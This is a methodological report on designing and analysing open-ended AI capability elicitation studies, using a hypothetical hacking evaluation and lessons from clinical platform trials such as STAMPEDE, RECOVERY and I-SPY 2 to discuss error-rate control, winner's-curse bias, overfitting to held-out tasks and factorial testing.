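An evaluator who knew there would be 20 methods could test each at 0.125%, but in an open study the number is unknown. *A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2021) describes how to control the family-wise error rate in a trial that gains arms, provided the investigators plan the additions beforehand. Greenstreet and colleagues developed the method using the leukaemia trial FLAIR as their example, because its investigators had planned to add a treatment but controlled only the pairwise error rate. They also warn that an earlier method for unplanned additions can leave the late arms with too little power.

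Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues write that keeping the family-wise error rate fixed after an unplanned addition requires tighter thresholds for the comparisons already running. Those comparisons then need more patients, which increases their overlap with the new arm and changes the calculation again. They consider it infeasible to control the family-wise rate across every comparison in a platform that keeps adding treatments.

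### Spending a fixed error budget

It is possible to control the family-wise rate over an unlimited list if the evaluator fixes a sequence of ever stricter thresholds in advance. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the thresholds. The evaluator therefore needs a sequence that never ends but whose sum never passes 2.5%. One such sequence gives the i-th method the threshold

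αᵢ = 2.5% / (i × (i + 1))

The i-th method gets 1/(i(i + 1)) of the error budget, so the first gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Each fraction equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so consecutive terms partly cancel and the total approaches 1 as methods are added. After 20 methods, the evaluator has used about 2.38% of the 2.5% budget, which leaves some for the 21st.

The later methods pay heavily for this guarantee. In the hacking study, a comparison across 40 held-out tasks has a standard error of about 4.3 points. With no correction, a method that truly adds 10 points has about a 65% chance of passing. Under the sequence above, its chance depends on its place in the queue:

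| Place in the queue | Threshold | Chance of detecting a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.42% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.083% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.023% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.006% | 6% |

The note-taking scaffold was the third method in that study, after repeated attempts and planning. Its 10-point gain has a p-value of about 1%, meaning a useless method would do at least as well about one time in a hundred. That is low enough to pass a 2.5% threshold, or the threshold for the first method in the queue, but not the stricter threshold for the third.

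More tasks would restore the power, but held-out tasks are often an evaluator's scarcest resource. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, an evaluator needs about 58 tasks at the 2.5% threshold and about 139 at the threshold for the tenth method in the queue.

The evaluator can reduce the penalty without losing the guarantee by adding the threshold of a method that passes to the next method's threshold. This works because a genuine pass uses none of the error budget, and after a false pass the family already contains an error, so another one doesn't raise the chance of at least one error. If both earlier methods had passed, the note-taking scaffold's threshold would have been 1.25% + 0.42% + 0.21%, or about 1.9%, and it would have passed too.

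The evaluator can also choose thresholds that fall more slowly. Any thresholds will work if the evaluator sets them in advance and they add up to no more than 2.5%. An evaluator who expects about ten methods might therefore give each 0.2% and save the remaining 0.5% for any that come later. When several methods join on the same date, the evaluator can put the most promising first, provided the order depends on the pilots and not on held-out results.

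### Controlling the share of false discoveries

For a long list of methods, an evaluator may do better with a looser standard, such as controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the methods declared better than the baseline. If ten methods pass and one is actually no better than the baseline, that is an error under the family-wise standard, even though the other nine findings are correct.

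Statisticians have developed "online" rules that control this rate as hypotheses arrive one at a time. A simple one, LOND, multiplies each threshold in a sequence like the one above by one more than the number of methods that have already passed:

αᵢ = 2.5% × (D + 1) / (i × (i + 1))

where D is the number of earlier passes. Suppose four of the first nine methods have passed. The tenth then faces a threshold of 0.11% instead of 0.023%, and its chance of showing a 10-point gain doubles from 12% to about 24%.

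The rule works because a false positive matters less when it joins a longer list. A method that passes after four others makes up at most a fifth of the declared successes, so the evaluator can set its threshold five times as high. This requires that each useless method have no more than its stated chance of passing, regardless of what happened in earlier tests. Fresh baseline runs help meet this condition, but reusing one lucky baseline for every method would violate it.

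Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2023), in *Online error rate control for platform trials*, simulated online error-control rules for trials that add arms over time. They found that these rules could bring the family-wise error rate well below that of uncorrected testing, while keeping noticeably more power than an equal split of the error rate.

However, online rules loosen the threshold for the next method after every success, and an evaluator can exploit this by submitting trivial variations of a scaffold that already works. Five such variations will probably all pass, and each pass will loosen the threshold further. The admission test requires a new method to work differently from those already in the study, and this requirement therefore protects the error rate as well as the budget.

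For most elicitation studies, testing each distinct method at the 2.5% significance level and reporting how many were tested is probably enough. A reader who sees that 3 of 20 methods passed can then work out that they should expect about 0.5 false positives if none of the methods worked. A useless scaffold that passes wastes some engineers' time in the next study, which is much less harm than a useless drug can do. A stricter rule makes sense when a single success has large consequences, such as when a developer will build a costly fine-tuning programme around whichever method passes.

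### Testing a ceiling claim

A ceiling claim, which says that no tested method reaches the threshold, needs different treatment from a search for methods that beat the baseline. In such a search, any one lucky result produces a false finding. An evaluator makes a ceiling claim only if every method's own test indicates that it falls below the threshold, so the claim can be false only if the evaluator is wrong about a method that truly reaches it.

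Suppose the danger threshold is c, and the evaluator tests at 2.5% whether each method's true success rate is below c. If method j actually reaches c, then

P(all methods pass) ≤ P(method j passes) ≤ 2.5%

The evaluator can thus test each method at the 2.5% level without correction, however many methods there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The argument holds even if the methods share tasks, and it does not depend on the baseline comparison.

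In the hacking study, suppose the danger threshold is a 65% success rate and scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points under every method. With 40 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 5.5 points, so a method passes if it scores below about 54%. The baseline (40%) and the note-taking scaffold (50%) both pass. If a later method scores 56%, the evaluator can't make the claim, even though that score is nine points below the threshold. The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, so METR's rule for unclear results would apply.

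The cost of adding methods here is a loss of power. A method with a true success rate of 45% has about a 95% chance of passing. If there are ten such methods and their results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

so a developer whose model really is below the threshold would fail to establish it four times in ten. The real chance is likely to be better, because all the methods face the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier example, all ten pass about 80% of the time. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind for two effective drugs with 90% power each. The chance of detecting both was 81% with almost no shared controls and 83% when the drugs shared them all.

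An evaluator can recover the lost power with fewer extra tasks than the shrinking thresholds would require. For ten independent methods to have a 95% chance of all passing, each needs a 99.5% chance, which takes about 60% more tasks per method than a 95% chance would. Methods far below the danger threshold barely reduce power because they almost always pass. For example, a method with a true rate of 20% would hardly ever score above 54% by luck. The loss of power comes from the strong methods, which are also the ones an evaluator most needs to include to make an honest ceiling claim.

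Evaluators can go without a correction only if they test every admitted method once and keep all the results. An evaluator who drops a method because it scored 56%, and then claims that the remaining methods are below the threshold, has removed the evidence the test relies on. Rerunning a failed method until it passes has a similar effect. ICH warns that changing a trial's size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis doesn't account for the change. METR's protocol avoids this problem by requiring a correction when a developer reruns all the tasks.

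The test applies to the best single method. If the ceiling applies to the combined score, the evaluator has to test that score directly, because ten methods could each pass with a score of 45% but together solve 70% of the tasks.

The two kinds of claim also create opposite incentives. Someone who wants to announce a better method gains from testing many and reporting the highest score, which is then likely to be too high. A developer who wants to make a ceiling claim has reason to test few, because each added method can only make the claim harder to establish. The false-claim rate would still be at most 2.5% if the developer tested only a single weak baseline. Keeping interim results from the people who decide which methods to add, as Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues also recommend, helps prevent this selective testing.

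None of these rules covers an untested method. The 2.5% limit applies only to the chance that the evaluator reaches a wrong conclusion about the listed methods because of luck in the tasks and attempts. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the standard scaffold and would have passed a test against a danger threshold of 60%, but it scored 78% with Claude Code.

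## Methods tuned on earlier results and the bias in reporting the best one

The error rates for a growing list of methods assume that no method was built around the tasks used to test it. This assumption usually holds in clinical trials. Abiraterone, for example, was a finished drug before it was added to STAMPEDE, and patients' results in the trial could not change the molecule. But the builders of a new scaffold have often read transcripts of the model failing the evaluation, or used an automated search to rewrite the scaffold until its score goes up. The new arm then depends on the data used to test it, and its score may rise for reasons that don't apply to any other task.

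### Learning from failures and fitting to tasks

Studying failures is a normal part of elicitation. Suppose the command-line tool in the hacking study cuts off any output after 200 lines, so the model keeps missing passwords that appear further down. A builder who fixes the tool by letting the model scroll will help it with any task that produces long output, including tasks nobody has written yet. METR's guidelines allow such fixes even when the failure first appears on a test task.

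Suppose the builder reads the transcript of a held-out task in which the password is in an old backup folder, and adds an instruction to search backup folders first. If all five attempts at the task now succeed where all five had failed, the score over 40 tasks rises by 2.5 points. But the builder has supplied part of the answer, and on most other networks the instruction will only waste tokens.

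The same instruction is harder to judge if the builder wrote it after seeing backup folders in ten development tasks. Real administrators may often leave passwords in such folders, or the pattern may just be a habit of the person who wrote the tasks. Held-out tasks can distinguish these explanations only if someone else wrote them.

Researchers can measure how closely a method has been fitted to its tasks more easily in automated searches, because they control which tasks the search sees. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search in which a model studies its own transcripts, rewrites its scaffold and tries again. The study split 89 command-line tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final measurement. On those 34 tasks, three models averaged 63.2% with the original scaffold and the same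 with the rewritten one. When the search and the measurement used the same tasks, the average gain for a single attempt was 2.1 points.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. That seems too strong, since the original gain was small and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a small real improvement. Still, the search found nothing that clearly carried over to new tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which such gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. But *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that its automatically designed scaffolds also worked on new classification datasets and, in mathematics, with models the search had not used.

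Adapting to a single task can also be legitimate. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its scaffold while it played 25 unfamiliar games, and its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same budget of 2,000 actions. The model learned only from feedback during the games. An attacker exploring a real network could adapt similarly, so an evaluator should allow adaptation within an attempt and count it against the budget. The problem arises when a method carries over knowledge of the held-out tasks from earlier runs.

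### What builders can learn from a reused test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing held-out data can substantially overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on the same held-out examples.

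Their solution, the reusable holdout, is an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the held-out data. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it releases only the training result, so the analyst learns little about the held-out data except that it gives a similar result. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it releases the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

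Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The held-out data needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget when the budget is large. The number of results an analyst can check is therefore limited mainly by how many of them fail to hold up.

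Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a team can't learn from small random changes in its score. With n test examples and k submissions, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

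(log k / n)^(1/3)

whereas an ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by √(k/n) if a team exploits it. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

These guarantees are of little use to an evaluator with 40 held-out tasks. The theorem for Thresholdout requires about a million examples to answer ten questions with an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. The theorem for the Ladder requires about 3,800 examples to keep the best reported score within 20 points of the truth after ten submissions. Both are worst-case results, and real participants may overfit far less. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, there had been little overfitting, and the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking.

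Another argument from Dwork and colleagues works with any number of tasks. Suppose a useless method that someone designed without seeing any held-out results has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the builders then receive one of h possible messages about the held-out results, they can respond with at most h different methods. The chance that their method is useless but passes is therefore at most

h × 2.5%

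The 2.5% limit on the chance of a false positive rises to 5% after one yes-or-no answer and to 20% after three, because three answers have eight possible sequences. An exact score from 200 attempts has 201 possible values, so a single score raises the limit above 100%, which provides no guarantee. An evaluator who has given three yes-or-no answers can restore the 2.5% limit by testing the next method at the 0.31% significance level.

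If builders need some feedback during a study, an evaluator could borrow a rule from a version of the Ladder that needs no preset margin. The evaluator announces a new best score only when it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the task-by-task difference. In the hacking study that is about 4.3 points, so the evaluator would not announce a score of 52% if the previous best were 50%. All the teams should share one Ladder, since they may exchange information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

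### Why the best score is too high

Even if builders learn nothing about the held-out tasks, the highest of several scores will be too high on average, because choosing the highest score also favours the luckiest method. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If K methods have the same true score μ and independent errors with standard error σ, the expected best score is

μ + κσ

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten methods κ is about 1.54. If every method has a true score of 40% and a standard error of 4 points, the best of the ten will average 40 + 1.54 × 4, or about 46%. The best of two would average about 42%, and the best of 50 about 49%.

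The bias is smaller when the methods succeed and fail on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises every score and doesn't help any one method win. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.7 the best of the ten averages about 43%. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 variants of a model can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones in the cases they consider. The bias is also smaller if one method is clearly better than the rest, since it will usually win without luck.

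Yang and Chen chose 27 because Meta had tested that many private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues also found that some companies were able to publish only their best result. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two. The difference was within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

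On a benchmark with many tasks, the bias can be small and still matter. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the tasks private does not remove this bias, because it comes from chance rather than from prior exposure to the tasks.

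Repeated selection on a small test set inflates the reported score much more. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. Each round produced four new versions, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models had studied failures from a separate pool of items, so the gap came from selection rather than exposure to the test items.

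Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used kind of optimiser that revises instructions based on past failures. When it used 16 items to choose between versions, the reported gain on a test of sorting bank customers' questions was 18.8 points, but the gain on held-out items was only 1.2 points. They did not test agents or scaffolds, where random variation between attempts could make the bias larger.

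Overestimating the best score is a cautious error for a ceiling claim, because the evaluator will tend to withhold the claim rather than make it falsely. But it could delay the release of a safe model or lead evaluators to build their next study around a method that scored well by luck.

### Fresh attempts and fresh tasks

The evaluator can correct the best score by running the winning method again, but how much of the bias this removes depends on the tasks used. A method may win because some of its attempts succeeded by luck, or because it happens to suit these 40 tasks better than it suits hacking tasks in general. New attempts at the same tasks remove only the first kind of luck, while new tasks remove both, along with any advantage from tuning the method on earlier results.

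Suppose that in the example with ten methods, attempts and tasks contribute equally to the variance of the scores. The builders have also fitted every method to the tasks, adding 5 points to each. The winner's average score would then break down as follows:

| | Original runs | New attempts, same tasks | New attempts, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Luck in the attempts | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
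| Luck in the choice of tasks | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Fitting to the tasks | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average score | 51.2 | 48.1 | 40 |

The evaluator should report the new result alone, because averaging it with an equal number of original runs would retain half of the bias that the new runs remove. If the aim is to find the best method, not just to measure the winner, the evaluator should rerun the top few methods, since the original winner may score below the runner-up in the new runs.

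New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator has to run the baseline on them too and compare the gains. In the hacking study, a gain measured on 40 tasks has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the difference between gains on two separate sets has a standard error of about 6 points. If a scaffold's gain falls from 10 points to 2, the cause could be fitting or chance. Reading the scaffold may show which it was sooner, for example if its prompt names a file from a held-out task.

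A small set of fresh tasks is still worth having. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in selection. This removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

An evaluator who also has to use the fresh tasks to choose between finalists can make better use of them with a procedure from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator freezes a shortlist, uses some of the tasks to decide how much weight each method gets, and scores the methods on the rest. The evaluator then repeats the weighting and scoring with many random splits and averages the results. This average measures how well the whole selection procedure works on new tasks, which may differ from how well any one winner performs.

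An evaluator who has no fresh tasks can still estimate the bias from the original results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues rank the models on many random samples of the tasks, measure how much each sample's winner drops in score on the full set, and scale that drop to the full number of tasks. When they picked a winner on half the tasks and checked its score on the other half, this correction reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. The method corrects for luck in picking the winner, but not for tuning on earlier results.

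The master protocol should specify in advance which methods the evaluator will rerun. The rerun score is a better estimate of what the method that first scored highest can do, but the original result must still count in the test of a ceiling claim.

### Access, retirement and records

The simplest protection is to withhold all information about the held-out tasks from builders until the study ends, while letting them see everything about the development tasks. This is much like how RECOVERY kept its interim results confidential.

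| | Development tasks | Held-out tasks during the study | Held-out tasks after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and automated searches | All results and transcripts | Nothing, or only the announcements in the protocol | Overall scores, and transcripts of retired tasks |
| People who admit new methods | Pilot results | Nothing | Full results |
| Colleague who runs the held-out tasks | All results and transcripts | All results and transcripts | All results and transcripts |

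The colleague who runs the held-out tasks will sometimes find a bug that the builders have to fix. The colleague should describe the fault to them without describing the task. For example, the report could say "the tool cuts off output after 200 lines", but not "the model missed the password in the backup folder". If the fault also affects other methods or the baseline, the builders should apply the fix to those too.

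Automated searches need the same separation. *HarnessCompass* (2026) gave its search 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for measurement. *MemoHarness* (2026) chose its final scaffold using validation results, without consulting the held-out tasks, although this meant a lower score on two benchmarks than the search had reached earlier. An elicitation study can divide its development tasks in the same way and submit one frozen version for the held-out runs.

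An evaluator should retire a held-out task as soon as a builder sees its transcript or someone publishes its solution. Only methods built or changed after the leak are suspect, so earlier comparisons can keep the task. When the study ends, the evaluator should also retire any task whose individual results will be published. Retired tasks can become development tasks for the next study, which then needs new held-out tasks and a new baseline run. If new tasks are scarce, publishing only overall scores will make the old ones last longer, though each published score still reveals something about them.

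Records matter most for variants run on the held-out tasks. A team that tries 500 prompts on development tasks and submits one gets an unbiased held-out score, however much luck raised that prompt's development score. But if a team runs three equally good versions on the held-out tasks and reports the best, it will overstate its score by about 3.4 points on average, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 4 points for each score. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. An elicitation study can be stricter and allow one held-out run per admitted version, with exceptions only for bugs and planned reruns.

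The log should cover every variant, including those the builders discard, and record its version, the date, the tasks, the result of each attempt, the tokens used and, if it was dropped, the reason. Software should write these entries automatically, because an automated search can produce hundreds of variants and people tend to forget the failures. The results for each task are worth keeping as well as the total, because they show how similar the variants were and therefore how much selection could have raised the best score. Yang and Chen had to make an assumption about that similarity because companies don't publish results for discarded variants.

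## Dropping methods and testing them in combination

Each method in an open study uses attempts that could go to another, so an evaluator who keeps adding methods also has to drop some. Dropping a method too early is a particular risk in elicitation because methods can work together. A prompt that adds little alone may add a great deal once the model has the right tools.

### Three rules for closing an arm

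STAMPEDE closes treatment arms that fail any of a series of increasingly strict interim tests. Each test uses the hazard ratio, which is the rate of failures in the treatment arm divided by the rate in the control arm, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. Failures include relapse, spread of the cancer and death from it. *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* (James, Sydes and colleagues, 2012) gives the maximum ratio for an arm to continue as 1.00 once the control arm has about 114 failures, 0.92 at 216 and 0.89 at 334. The investigators hoped for a ratio of 0.75, and a drug that effective had a 95% chance of passing each test. A drug with no effect had a 50% chance of passing the first test, but only a 10% chance of passing the third.

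Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, passed the first analysis but had a ratio of 0.98 at the second, where it needed 0.92. On 6 April 2011 the steering committee closed both arms that contained it, and the randomisation system stopped assigning patients to them that afternoon.

An evaluator can set similar hurdles on development tasks without revealing anything about the held-out ones. Suppose that in each round, the evaluator in the hacking study runs each of the 40 development tasks once with the new method and once with the baseline. The evaluator wants a method that truly adds 10 points to have about a 95% chance of surviving each check. If scores vary as much as on the held-out tasks, the evaluator should drop a method that is more than 5 points behind the baseline after one round, behind at all after two, or less than 3 points ahead after five. These thresholds would eliminate about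 half of all useless methods within two rounds, at a cost of $800 each instead of $2,000.

Interim figures can change a lot with longer follow-up. Mason, Clarke and colleagues (2017) report in *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer* that after a median follow-up of 69 months, celecoxib's hazard ratio for failures was 0.87, which would have cleared even the third hurdle. But its hazard ratio for deaths was 0.98, so closing the arm doesn't seem to have deprived patients of an effective drug. An evaluator who screens methods by partial progress, such as how many steps of a break-in the model completes, has the same problem, because the early measure may not match the final one.

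I-SPY 2 closes an arm based on the drug's predicted chance of success in a later 300-patient trial. A drug "graduates", leaving I-SPY 2 as a success, when that chance is at least 85% in some group of patients. The investigators drop it if the chance falls below 10% in every group. No arm can have more than 120 patients, so a drug that stays between the two limits can't occupy the trial indefinitely.

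RECOVERY had no hard stopping rule. Under its charter, an independent committee, which alone saw the interim results, had to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally. The committee assumed it would recommend stopping early for benefit only if the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. With a threshold that strict, even twenty looks at the data would barely raise the false-positive rate.

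The committee came under pressure over hydroxychloroquine in May 2020, when a medical journal published a study linking the drug to 34% higher mortality. The study used hospital records, without randomisation. The UK regulator told RECOVERY to stop recruiting to that arm, but recruitment continued after the committee reviewed the trial's own data. By 4 June, when the journal's study was retracted, the trial's data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, and the investigators closed the arm the next day. An evaluator may face similar pressure when another laboratory announces that a scaffold doesn't work, and should base any decision to close that arm on the evaluation's own results.

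RECOVERY's strict threshold is also useful for ceiling claims. Suppose the danger threshold is a 65% success rate and a method scores 20% after one attempt at each of the 40 held-out tasks. If its true rate were 65%, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, so the score is six standard errors below the threshold. The colleague who runs the held-out tasks can stop there, save $1,600 and count the method as below the threshold. If the protocol allows early stopping only for scores more than three standard errors below the threshold, the early check adds about 0.1 percentage points to the 2.5% chance of a false claim. But a method that the evaluator drops based on development tasks alone belongs on the list of untested methods.

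Numerical hurdles are easier for a small team to run than a committee is, and they leave less room to bend the rules. The protocol can still let the colleague who sees the results override a hurdle for a stated reason, such as a bug.

### How I-SPY 2 predicts success

I-SPY 2 counts a complete response when surgeons find no cancer left in the breast or lymph nodes. Tests of three tumour markers sort patients into eight subtypes. Rugo, Olopade and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

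1. A statistical model calculates how probable each possible response rate is, for every drug and subtype. For patients who have not yet had surgery, it uses changes in tumour size on MRI scans to predict the outcome.
2. From these probabilities, the model calculates the chance that each drug beats the control in each subtype.
3. The randomisation system assigns 20% of new patients to control. It divides the rest among the drugs in proportion to each drug's chance of beating the control in the patient's subtype.
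4. The model imagines a 300-patient trial with equal arms and calculates its chance of reaching statistical significance, averaged over the possible response rates.

Berry, who designed the trial, says in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) that the team repeated the calculations every month. Nine of 23 treatments graduated between 2010 and 2022.

The first was a combination of two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, added to standard chemotherapy. It went to 72 patients, with 44 concurrent controls:

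| Patient group | Response with both drugs | Response on control | Chance of being better | Predicted success in a 300-patient trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HER2-negative | 33% | 22% | 91% | 53% |
| Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative | 14% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Triple-negative | 51% | 26% | 99% | 88% |

Triple-negative tumours lack all three of the receptors that common breast cancer drugs target. If the true response rates in that group were exactly 51% and 26%, a 300-patient trial would succeed more than 99% of the time. The prediction is lower because the rates are uncertain. A rough version of the calculation is

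predicted success ≈ Φ[(d − 1.96f) / √(u² + f²)]

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, d is the estimated difference, u is its current uncertainty and f is the standard error that the future trial would have. Here d is 25 points, u is about 11.6 and f is about 5.4, which gives 87%. For all HER2-negative patients the same formula gives 54%. The drugs were probably better than control in that wider group, but a trial of 300 patients would have had little more than an even chance of proving it.

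An evaluator could use the same calculation to decide which methods deserve a full held-out run. The planned run of 40 tasks, with five attempts at each, would take the place of the future trial, and the current uncertainty would come from the development tasks.

### Giving promising methods more attempts

An evaluator can apply I-SPY 2's adaptive randomisation to elicitation by replacing cancer subtypes with types of task, such as attacking a website or analysing a program without its source code. The evaluator then gives more attempts on each type to the methods that are doing well on it.

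A formula from REMAP-CAP, a platform trial for patients with severe pneumonia, is simple enough for an evaluator to use. Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022), in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*, applied it to simulated patients. Each treatment's share is proportional to

√(θ / (n + 1))

where θ is the probability that the treatment is the best one and n is the number of patients who have already received it. Suppose three methods have had 50 attempts each on website tasks, and their probabilities of being best are 70%, 25% and 5%. If the evaluator reserves 40% of attempts for the baseline, as Sirkis and colleagues did for usual care in their larger simulation, the next 100 attempts divide into 40 for the baseline and 32, 19 and 9 for the three methods. The square root keeps the leader from taking nearly everything, and dividing by n + 1 favours methods with few attempts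 so far.

In a simulated trial of dexamethasone against usual care, the formula assigned the drug to 39% of the patients who needed no oxygen and 70% of those on ventilators. In the real trial, dexamethasone had helped ventilated patients most and had not helped those who needed no oxygen. But adapting the shares gave the simulated two-arm trial less power than fixed randomisation. With three drugs and a control, it increased the power to detect dexamethasone's benefit but reduced the power to detect a weaker drug's benefit. An evaluator comparing one new method with a baseline should therefore split the attempts equally, and adapt the shares only when testing several new methods.

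Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, advise starting with a period of fixed allocation, so that the trial doesn't adapt to chance early results. They also cite a suggestion that adaptive designs are worthwhile only if the wait for each patient's outcome is less than a quarter of the recruitment period. Because RECOVERY counted deaths at 28 days, the simulated trial had to assign its first 2,720 patients (42.5% of the total) equally. A hacking attempt, however, may finish within hours, so an evaluator could begin adapting on the second day.

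Adaptive allocation makes simple averages misleading. Across I-SPY 2, 37% of patients on the drug neratinib had a complete response, compared with 20% on control. Berry estimates that the figure for neratinib would have been 27% if the trial had spread the drug evenly across subtypes. The extra 10 points benefited the patients, who were more likely to get a drug that suited them. But an evaluator who reported a simple average would overstate a method's score, because the method had received more of the tasks it was good at. The evaluator can correct for this by calculating the success rate for each type of task and weighting it by that type's share of the task set. A simpler option is to adapt only on the development tasks and give every method the same number of attempts at each held-out task.

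### Why RECOVERY combined treatments

In RECOVERY, each patient could be assigned to only one of the first four drugs, so someone assigned to dexamethasone was unavailable for the hydroxychloroquine arm. From April 2020 the investigators added most new treatments in a factorial design, in which each patient is assigned separately for each group of treatments and can therefore contribute to several comparisons. In the winter of 2020–21, the comparisons of aspirin and colchicine each recruited more than 10,000 patients without slowing recruitment to the antibody treatments.

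If a trial splits 400 patients equally among drug A, drug B, both drugs and neither, then 200 patients receive A and 200 do not, and the same is true of B. An ordinary trial with a shared control would need 600 patients to make the same comparisons, with 200 in each of its three groups.

The first drug to join in this way was tocilizumab, which reduces inflammation. Patients whose condition worsened within 21 days of joining could enter a second randomisation, whatever their earlier treatment. *Tocilizumab in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that 31% of 2,022 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 35% of 2,094 on usual care. Since 82% of the patients were already receiving corticosteroids such as dexamethasone, the trial mostly measured the effect of adding tocilizumab to corticosteroids.

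REMAP-CAP groups its treatments into domains. According to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, each domain covers one therapeutic area and contains at least two mutually exclusive options, one of which may be no treatment. A patient receives one option from every domain they are eligible for. The review *Platform trials* reports more than 24,000 randomisations among about 14,000 patients, and *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that nearly half the patients took part in more than one domain. The design can also detect treatments that depend on each other. An example from REMAP-CAP is a steroid that works only when the patient is also taking an effective antiviral.

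Domains suit elicitation well. A study could have one for prompts, one for toolsets and one for the model's weights, where the options are the original weights and each fine-tuned version. Two scaffolds that both control the order of the model's actions belong in the same domain, because they cannot run together.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 independent attempts in each of four cells, with these success rates:

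| | Standard tools | New toolset |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard prompt** | 20% | 30% |
| **New prompt** | 30% | 60% |

Each method adds 10 points alone, so separate comparisons with the baseline would suggest 20 + 10 + 10 = 40% for the pair. The actual rate is 60%. The interaction is the difference between the toolset's effect with the new prompt and its effect without it:

(60 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 20 points

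A possible cause is that the toolset includes a debugger that the model rarely opens unless the prompt explains when to use it.

The interaction depends on all four rates, so its standard error includes the noise from all four cells:

√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100] = 9.1 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the two methods probably reinforce each other, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evaluator would need about 650 attempts per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. Even RECOVERY, with more than 4,000 patients, could not settle such a question. Tocilizumab seemed to reduce deaths more among patients on corticosteroids (p = 0.01), but Abani and colleagues had run many tests and thought the difference might be due to chance.

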